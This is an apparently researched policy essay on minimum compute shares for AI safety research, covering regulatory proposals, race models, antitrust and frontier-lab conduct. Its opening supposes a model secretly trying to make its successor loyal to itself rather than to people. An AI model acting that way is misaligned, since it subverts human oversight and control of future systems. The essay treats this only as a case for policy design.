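A fixed share also stays the same whatever a company discovers. Suppose a company catches its best model trying to make the next model loyal to itself instead of to people. The sensible response is to stop using the model until the problem is fixed, but a compute rule would let the company keep using it for capability research as long as that research stayed within 5 percent. The rule also gives a company no credit for choosing a safer but less efficient way to build its models.

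A ceiling on risk would address both problems, because a company would have to withdraw the dangerous model or choose the safer method to stay below the limit. The AI Futures Project considers this option ideal, but it requires competent assessors who can quantify the risk and withstand pressure from the companies. The group also worries that a monthly ceiling would do little for long-term alignment research, and that a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked.

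A compute share is much harder to abuse in this way, since the same percentages apply to every company and violations are easier to prove. That is a good reason to prefer it while risk assessment is immature. The case for it depends on the rule being simple enough to enforce, so every exception or special category that lawmakers add weakens that case.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that the United States could keep such a rule for long on its own. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely.

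### A threshold before any reallocation

The Institute for Progress published *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) one day after the AI Futures Project published its plan. The paper proposes an "if-then" approach. The government would work out which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff away from the risky research.

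Those resources could go to safety research, to protecting society against the effects of AI, or to spreading the benefits of existing models through inference and new applications. A company could therefore respond by serving more customers without giving safety research any more compute.

Fist and colleagues give examples of possible thresholds but do not propose adopting any of them. One example is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method. Another is a certain amount of total harm from a series of incidents with misaligned models.

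Fist and colleagues propose that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main centre for evaluating AI, write guidelines in advance on the "appropriate resource allocation" between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The guidelines would also explain how companies could move researchers and compute while staying commercially viable. Fist and colleagues don't suggest a percentage or ask companies or the government to commit to following the guidelines. They would also let the centre pay companies directly for safety work, for example by subsidising compute for alignment teams.

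The plan is cautious because Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure that slowing AI research would be worthwhile. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they say they want measures that are cheap or useful even if the risks turn out to be small. The Institute for Progress also wants to avoid putting careful companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that others could misuse. A permanent 25 percent minimum would not be low-regret if automated research proved harmless, because companies would have used a quarter of their compute on a problem that did not exist.

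Requiring a minimum share only after a company passes a threshold would delay safety work. If a company passes the threshold in March and only then moves a fifth of its compute to safety, it may not have useful results until much later. A threshold based on incidents is especially late, because the harm must already have happened. Even a small minimum before the threshold would give the company a working safety programme to expand.

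Despite their different percentages, the two plans are similar. The AI Futures Project also ties its strictest limits to a level of AI capability, and the Institute for Progress also wants better ways to check how companies use their chips. Fist and colleagues think the government could already enforce rules inside the United States by threatening legal action. They consider the technology for verifying international agreements immature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on it. They want companies to publish how they divide their compute but oppose a law requiring it, so outsiders might be unable to tell whether a company had reallocated any compute under their plan.

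### Who should give up the compute

Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, capability research would lose almost all its compute, and customers would get more than they have now. Gan examines whether this approach provides compute for safety with the least sacrifice. The imaginary company in Gan's model starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The model covers the period from an Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, a regulator tries to reduce the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

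In the baseline, the speed of progress depends on the model doing the research and the compute it has:

pace = research productivity of the current model × √(capability research share × total compute)

Because of the square root, research slows by a smaller proportion than its compute is cut. A company that halves its research share still progresses at about 71 percent of its previous pace (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). Gan also assumes that total compute doubles every six months and that models become ten times as productive at research by the end of the period.

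Suppose the company raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent. If the extra 20 points come from capability research, that share falls from 50 to 30 percent. At any given date and level of capability, the pace of capability progress is then √(30/50), or about 77 percent, of the baseline. If the 20 points come from compute used to serve customers, capability research keeps its 50 percent and the pace doesn't change.

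The results below come from Gan's formulas, although he does not work through this exact case. The customers' loss is a percentage of the value they would have received during the 18 months at full speed.

| Result | Compute taken from capability research | Compute taken from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Shares for research, safety and customers | 30, 25 and 45 percent | 50, 25 and 25 percent |
| Pace at a given date and capability | 77 percent of baseline | Unchanged |
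| Time to the end of the period | About 21 months | 18 months |
| Speed of learning about safety | 62 percent faster | 62 percent faster |
| Value customers lose | 31 to 58 percent | 25 percent |
| Chance of catastrophe, from 75 percent | 36 percent | 46 percent |

Taking compute from capability research reduces the risk more because it gives safety researchers three more months to learn before the most capable models arrive. Customers also lose more, even though they keep their 45 percent, because they have to wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research frees when it finishes. Their loss is 58 percent if they could have used all of that freed compute at once, and 31 percent if they could have used none of it.

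Both versions cause a far larger loss than the 11.5 percent that Gan allows in his main comparisons. A 25 percent minimum is therefore much more demanding than the policies behind his headline results.

### The 63.5 percent threshold

In Gan's analysis, whether additional safety compute should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much compute customers could use once that research is complete. For a company near his main policy, with about 15 percent of its compute on safety, the threshold is 63.5 percent of the company's compute. If customers could use more than that, the next small increase in safety compute should come from them, because taking it from capability research would delay completion, and customers with more to gain from completion lose more from a delay. If they could use less, the increase should come from capability research.

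Customers would have 95 percent, well above the threshold, if they could use everything except a 5 percent safety share, but they would be well below it if they were limited to their original 45 percent.

The threshold varies considerably with the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute, a legal minimum should be worthwhile however much customers can use later, because cutting a large research programme causes less delay. Gan points out that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Subtracting the highest estimate for free users leaves about 66 percent, still slightly above the 64 percent mark. But some of that was Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, so its share for capability research could be above or below that mark.

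How customers value extra compute matters even more. In the baseline, Gan assumes that four times as much service is worth twice as much to them. If its value levels off faster, the harm from taking compute away from customers grows quickly, and the compute should come from capability research instead. He notes that estimates of short-term demand for AI services imply that value does level off quickly. This favours slowing capability research, although demand may respond differently over several years.

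### Modelled risks and fixed shares

Gan's best policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent when customers pay and lose no more than 11.5 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

These starting risks are assumptions. The 75 percent comes from an example whose numbers the AI Futures Project chose to illustrate its risk ceiling. In the same example, good regulation reduces the risk to 40 percent. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would have this effect and set the productivity of safety research to match. His policy then leaves the risk at 51 percent, but the result would be 58 percent if the pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, and 43 percent if the pause reduced it to 30 percent. The model can therefore help compare policies, but it provides no evidence that AI has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe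 or that more safety compute would prevent one.

It also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the final level of capability. In a version where the danger continues at full strength, the chance of catastrophe is still about 99 percent under a fixed safety share.

To lower the risk to 51 percent, the company has to do most of its safety research early. More than a third of its compute goes to safety at first, and the share falls back to 5 percent halfway through the growth in capability. A constant share of about 15 percent costs customers the same amount but leaves the risk at 58 percent. A simpler rule achieves most of the improvement, leaving the risk at 52 percent. It sets the safety share at about 26 percent for the first 30 percent of the growth in capability and 5 percent after that.

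This seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's view that extra time is most valuable late in the process. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about safety research. In Gan's baseline, a month of safety work is equally productive whether the company has weak or strong models, and early discoveries protect against everything that follows. The AI Futures Project expects stronger models to be much better at alignment research. In Gan's model, safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period before it could make sense to raise its share relative to customers' share, which is possible if AI ends up doing most of the research.

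Gan's finding on constant shares is more encouraging for lawmakers, who would have to choose a number before knowing how well safety research works. He tested 13 scenarios, varying assumptions such as how productive safety research is and whether its lessons still apply to stronger models. In the ten scenarios where safety work does not advance capability, a constant share chosen in advance under the 11.5 percent limit was never more than 0.15 percentage points worse than the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. This is because the best share within that limit is nearly the same whether safety research turns out to be weak or strong. A constant share is still about 7 points worse than the policy that puts safety first and reduces its share later.

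### When safety research also advances capability

The result changes if safety research makes models more capable. Gan tests a case in which a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of compute for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes the same ratio, treating 25 percent on published safety research as equivalent to another 5 percent on capability research.

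In the example of raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, taking the compute from capability research would then slow progress to about 83 percent of the baseline pace instead of 77 percent. Taking it from customers would speed progress up by about 4 percent instead of leaving the pace unchanged.

A constant share chosen in advance can then be up to 5.9 percentage points worse than the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. The share chosen in advance performs almost as well as before, leaving a risk of 58.7 percent instead of 58.1. But customers lose less because faster progress brings them better models sooner, so a regulator who knew this could have required much more safety research for the same loss to customers. In this model, it is therefore more useful to find out how much safety research advances capability than how productive it is.

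The assumed help from safety research could also decide whether the AI Futures Project's shares keep the delay within Gan's 12-month limit. If only 5 percent of compute advanced capability, his formulas would put the end of the period at about 33 months without that help, 15 months later than at full speed. With it, the period would end at about 28 months, a delay of about 10 months.

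## How competition bears on promises of resources

A company can't use chips it reserves for safety to keep up with its rivals, so competition is an obvious explanation for why there are so few firm pledges of resources. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026 when it made its promises to delay development depend on its competitors. The strength of this explanation depends on what each company expects the others to do and how much of the danger they share.

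### Two companies and a safety share

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, has one invented rival, Brackwell. Each has promised to give safety research a tenth of its compute, and each could cut that share and use the compute for its next model instead. The numbers below stand for how well each company does, with Larkfield's result first.

| | Brackwell keeps its share | Brackwell cuts its share |
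|---|---|---|
| Larkfield keeps its share | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Larkfield cuts its share | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Brackwell keeps its share, Larkfield gets a payoff of 3 by keeping its own and 4 by cutting it, because the extra chips give it the better model. If Brackwell cuts, Larkfield gets 1 by keeping and 2 by cutting. Larkfield therefore does better by cutting whatever Brackwell does. The same is true of Brackwell, so both cut and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept their promises. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The promises make no difference because there is no penalty for breaking them. A fine of more than 1 would be enough to make both companies keep their word.

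If a cut by either company raises the risk of an accident that would hurt both, we can account for this by subtracting 2 from both results whenever at least one company cuts.

| | Brackwell keeps its share | Brackwell cuts its share |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield keeps its share | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| Larkfield cuts its share | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Brackwell keeps its share, Larkfield now does better by keeping its own, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Once both keep their shares, neither has a reason to stop. But if Brackwell cuts, Larkfield still does better by cutting too, because it faces the accident risk either way and would fall behind if it kept its share. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

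The outcome now depends on how much the two companies trust each other. Larkfield should keep its share if it thinks Brackwell is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If the shared loss were 10 instead of 2, a 10 percent chance would be enough. Trust is harder with more rivals, because a cut by any one of them would cause the shared loss. If Larkfield had four rivals, each independently 80 percent likely to keep its share, the chance that all four did so would be only 41 percent.

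*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, applies the same reasoning to the choice between building superintelligent AI and holding off. In its model, if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, then once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 percent, a side does best to hold off if its rival does too. The difficulty is then for each side to be sure that the other will hold off.

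The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If a loser's AI can also cause one, the case for restraint is stronger. In the invented example, suppose each cut makes both companies lose 2, so each loses 4 if both cut. If Brackwell cuts, Larkfield now gets −1 by keeping its share and −2 by cutting, so it does better to keep its share whatever Brackwell does. A company that believes its own carelessness is a serious danger therefore has a reason to protect its safety budget even if its rivals are careless.

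### What the race models assume and find

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The winner is the team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone. When no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each chooses:

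safety level = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

n is the number of teams, and μ is the range of their possible capabilities. When μ is large, skill matters more than taking risks. e is how much a team minds losing to another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster).

If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. A team that gives up some safety is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous. If losing matters only half as much to two teams, they both choose full safety.

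More information makes this race more dangerous. With the same two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each learns its own capability, and stays at 67 percent if each also learns the other's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, takes more risks.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy makes restraint harder. They model two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading company's capability exceeds what that knowledge can keep safe, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. If companies can hide their progress for a while, one can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so each is more tempted to race ahead.

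The two models differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. Companies reset their compute budgets regularly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to resource promises. A company could also reassure rivals by publishing its safety share, without revealing how capable its newest model is and therefore how close the race is.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing, where companies slow to the speed of safety progress. Of these two outcomes, they find that only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, the same two companies could settle into either, as in the stag hunt. Both do better by pacing together than by racing together if the risk of disaster outweighs the profit growth they give up by slowing down. Faster safety progress also favours pacing, which gives a company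 a reason to fund research that its rivals can use.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each company buys compute and splits it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Higher performance can also make an AI model harder to keep safe. If this effect is strong enough, cheaper compute makes the race between identical companies more dangerous. A small subsidy to one company can make a disaster more likely, but a very large one can make a disaster unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized company can concentrate on safety.

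Their formulas also imply that a company could keep its promised share every year while its models became steadily more dangerous. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of their compute, and that doubling performance cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster to a quarter. If a company keeps 10 percent of its compute on safety while its total doubles, those odds fall by about 29 percent, for example from 10 to 1 to about 7 to 1. To hold them steady, it would have to quadruple its safety compute while doubling the rest, which would raise the safety share to about 18 percent. This result depends on the assumed effect of performance, which may be too strong.

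*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of that pool into speed. Beyond a certain number of companies, they race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so the company may as well try to win.

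Their model is more encouraging about promises. If one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A blog post with no penalty for breaking the promise would hardly be convincing, but a minimum for safety spending that outside evaluators check and a regulator can enforce might be.

### What a company gains by breaking its promise

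Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends the single-company model from the previous section to three competing companies. If they race, they face the same 18-month period and 75 percent chance of catastrophe as the single company did at full speed. If a common rule limited all three to the research share that was best for them as a group, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent.

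Companies in this model race mainly because each bears only part of the harm that its speed adds, and because arriving first improves its chance of commercial leadership. The commercial contest accounts for about 65 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would put half of their compute into research. The model therefore shows how much competition might matter but doesn't measure how hard real companies are racing.

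A common safety share reduces risk much less than a common limit on research. If every company had to give safety 25 percent of its compute but could choose its own research share, the risk would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. In the single-company model, the same safety share left a risk of 46 percent when the compute was taken from customers. The risk is probably higher under competition because companies speed up once safety work has made speed less dangerous. Gan makes a similar criticism of the White House Accord, which audits safety but lets companies choose how much compute to put into research.

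Restraint by one company also achieves far less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. Gan warns that rivals' responses depend on how the market rewards the winner and need not reinforce restraint. He is therefore less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one company can achieve by restraining itself first.

Gan's formula for arrival dates also gives the time a company would save by breaking a promise, although he does not work through this case. Suppose a company has 50 percent of its compute on capability research and 5 percent on safety. If it moved all its safety compute to capability research, it would finish only about 16 days sooner over the 18 months. If it started with 25 percent on safety and cut that to 5 percent, it would finish almost two months sooner. Competition is therefore a reasonable objection to a large safety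 share but a weak one to a share of a few percent, unless a two-week lead would decide the race.

Experiments suggest that people respond to rivals much as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)*, participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had just chosen it, and falling behind also made them more likely to choose it. A company has lawyers, a board and a reputation to protect, so it may react more slowly than a person playing a short game.

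### OpenAI's research compute under pressure

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. It cites ten current and former employees who said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT.

Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project. Several people close to the company said executives had often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or had given them too little compute to test their ideas. The teams behind OpenAI's video and image models felt neglected, and the company had closed some other projects.

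In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude got better at writing code. One former employee said OpenAI had less freedom to slow down because competitors could pull ahead.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said long-term, foundational research still took up "the majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Both accounts could be right if Chen counts long-term work on language models as foundational research, since that category could have most of the compute while researchers with other ideas get very little.

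These accounts concern long-term research in general, and none includes a figure for safety. Some of the disputes were also partly scientific. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, left after executives rejected his requests for more compute and staff. But people familiar with the dispute said that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with his approach and thought its existing methods were more promising. The executives may therefore have rejected the requests on scientific grounds rather than because of competition from Google.

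The report still matters for safety because alignment research on future systems also takes a long time and does little for next quarter's product, so it would be vulnerable to the same pressure unless something protected its budget. Besides competition from rivals, the Superalignment team's loss of influence inside the company probably contributed to its shortage. Most of the people who described the shortage said that it got worse after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

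### Clauses about rivals in safety frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both take rivals into account in their safety frameworks. OpenAI says that if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released or developed a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

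Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause when OpenAI introduced it. The conditions set a limit, because OpenAI has promised to keep stronger protections than the careless company. But if that company has almost no protections, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still keep that promise. The condition on overall risk would then be the only real limit, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

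OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's requirement to announce changes covers formal adjustments but not this routine judgement, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a release without any public notice.

Google DeepMind is more explicit about the problem of acting alone. It says some of its protections would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When it introduced an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem" for the same reason.

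When Google DeepMind decides whether it can release a model that could help someone cause severe harm, it considers what similar public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are as capable and have few safeguards, it judges the risk its own release adds to be "likely low". It can also accept security below its recommended level if it matches what other companies use for similar models.

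OpenAI has to do better than a careless competitor, whereas Google DeepMind only has to match others on security. Two companies with a matching rule could each justify weak security by pointing to the other. Google DeepMind also applies its matching rule on security to models that could greatly accelerate AI research, but it does not list rivals' models among its considerations when judging whether its other safeguards for such a model are good enough. Leaving them out is sensible because a second uncontrolled research system could add a great deal of danger even if one already existed.

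Meta defines its thresholds by catastrophic outcomes. Such a threshold could account for competitors' models without a separate clause about them, because a new model adds less to a danger that other models already create. How much this matters depends on whether Meta counts the total danger or only the danger its own model adds.

A company could write a clause like these for resources instead of protections. It could promise 10 percent of its research compute to safety as long as its main competitors did the same and outside evaluators confirmed it. In the stag hunt, such a promise would assure each company that the others were cooperating and release it if they stopped. The companies would have to agree on what counts as safety research, and one careless company could release all the others unless the promise allowed for a few exceptions.

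### The employees' letter and the companies that slowed down

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement by July 29, 2026, the day after its publication. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

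The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Chen, as well as Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time or to give safety a fixed share of compute. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

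They also disagreed about what to build. Danny Sawyer of Google said deliberate pacing was extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel this pressure, because they see the decisions and many of them compete with one another. It is weaker evidence that a company cannot act alone, because that belief gives executives an excuse not to go first. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training without any agreement from its rivals.

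Meta, by contrast, was speeding up that summer. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reported on July 9 that the company was accelerating its AI push under its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. The report came almost six weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so Meta was not taking advantage of the pause when it released the model. PYMNTS was still contrasting the two companies in August.

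Google's position was less clear. In September, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. Google and Meta signed the Accord later that month, but neither seems to have announced a pause like OpenAI's.

A company can speed up while the leaders slow down without undermining a pacing arrangement. In the version of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh study, a company that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader decides how far ahead to go before it waits. Meta's acceleration would fit this pattern if Meta was behind. It would become a problem if the leaders responded by ending their pauses early or cutting their safety budgets.

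### Agreements and antitrust law

Companies could escape a prisoner's dilemma by making an agreement, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei wanted the US government to give frontier companies waivers so that they could coordinate on safety. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

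Gomez has a commercial interest too, since the largest companies could write rules that favor them over Cohere, but his concern is reasonable. If five companies agreed to limit capability research, they would face less competition as well as less danger, and outsiders would struggle to tell which had motivated them.

A shared minimum for safety research would probably be easier to defend than a shared limit on development, because each company could still build models as fast as the rest of its compute allowed. The difference shrinks as the minimum grows, and at 25 percent the agreement could slow development considerably if the compute came from capability research. A legal minimum would largely avoid the problem, because companies would not need a private agreement.

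Antitrust law also gives a company no reason to keep the share of resources it devotes to safety secret or low. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety. A company can likewise make its own resource pledge without waiting for either, although doing so gives it no assurance about what its rivals will do.

### The case for a race to the top

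The opposing view, often called a "race to the top", is that competition can reward companies for being safer. Suppose that, in the first table, a company earns an extra 2 from customers and recruits whenever it keeps its safety share. If Brackwell kept its share, Larkfield would get 5 by keeping its own and 4 by cutting it. If Brackwell cut its share, Larkfield would get 3 by keeping and 2 by cutting. Larkfield would keep its share in either case, so it would not need to trust Brackwell.

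Customers are one possible source of this reward. Jensen and colleagues point out that few people would buy a fast but unsafe self-driving car, so safety and commercial success can go together. Nick Reese, a former US Homeland Security official, made a similar comparison with airlines, which people expect to be on time and not to crash. CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, is more cautious and says that companies' business models may lead users to demand either more or less safety and security.

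Customers can reward a company only for safety work they notice. A business may pay more for a model that doesn't delete its files, but it can't easily judge research on controlling systems several generations away. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to support product safety and security much more than the open-ended alignment research that the Superalignment team was meant to do. A company could respond to its customers by increasing its total safety budget while cutting alignment research of this kind.

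Staff can also put pressure on a company. Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's work on how its models should respond to users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She left for Anthropic, and two people familiar with her departure said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" task. The September wave of support for slowing down followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned about the technology. These cases suggest companies can lose people over safety, but they do not show that researchers choose employers by the size of their safety budgets.

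The strongest evidence for a race to the top, in which rivals match each other's safety standards, is what companies did in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic moved staff to safety and security without being legally required to, and OpenAI also moved compute. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. When Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, Altman, who leads its closest rival, quickly called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same.

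However, opening an office to evaluators costs much less than giving up a quarter of the compute, so this success may not extend to resource pledges. The moves also came after security incidents that had embarrassed the companies and alarmed many of their staff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies show more restraint when the risk of disaster rises, even if customers and recruits don't reward it. Greater fear among the competing companies therefore explains the events of 2026 about as well as a race to the top does.

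### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

The best test would be to track a company's safety share before and after a rival releases a better model. The share should fall if competition mainly discourages safety, as the company moves chips and staff to its response, but hold steady or rise if competition rewards safety. Monthly figures covering several releases would be much more useful here than Anthropic's figures for a single week in July.

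The type of safety work a company funds would also help show why it funds it. A race to the top should increase spending on safety that customers can see, such as reliable products and protection against hackers. If alignment research on future models grew just as fast, fear of a shared catastrophe or the convictions of the company's leaders would explain that growth better than commercial rewards would. Evaluators would need separate figures for each kind of work to make this comparison.

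A published minimum would provide another test. If Anthropic promised 10 percent of its research compute to safety and its rivals raised their own shares within a few months, that would support Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' hope that a convincing commitment spreads. If the rivals kept their shares low and used the extra compute to catch up, the prisoner's dilemma would seem the better description. Evaluators would have to check the rivals' actual allocations, since a company could promise more without changing them.

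A company that would like to give safety more compute but fears falling behind should welcome a minimum that binds all its rivals equally. Amodei has asked for laws that would slow every frontier company, which is consistent with that position. But neither his outline for legislation nor the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June includes a minimum share for safety. Fear of rivals is therefore probably not the only reason companies avoid fixed shares. They may also want to stay free to reassign their chips, or may doubt that anyone can define safety research well enough to set a legal minimum.
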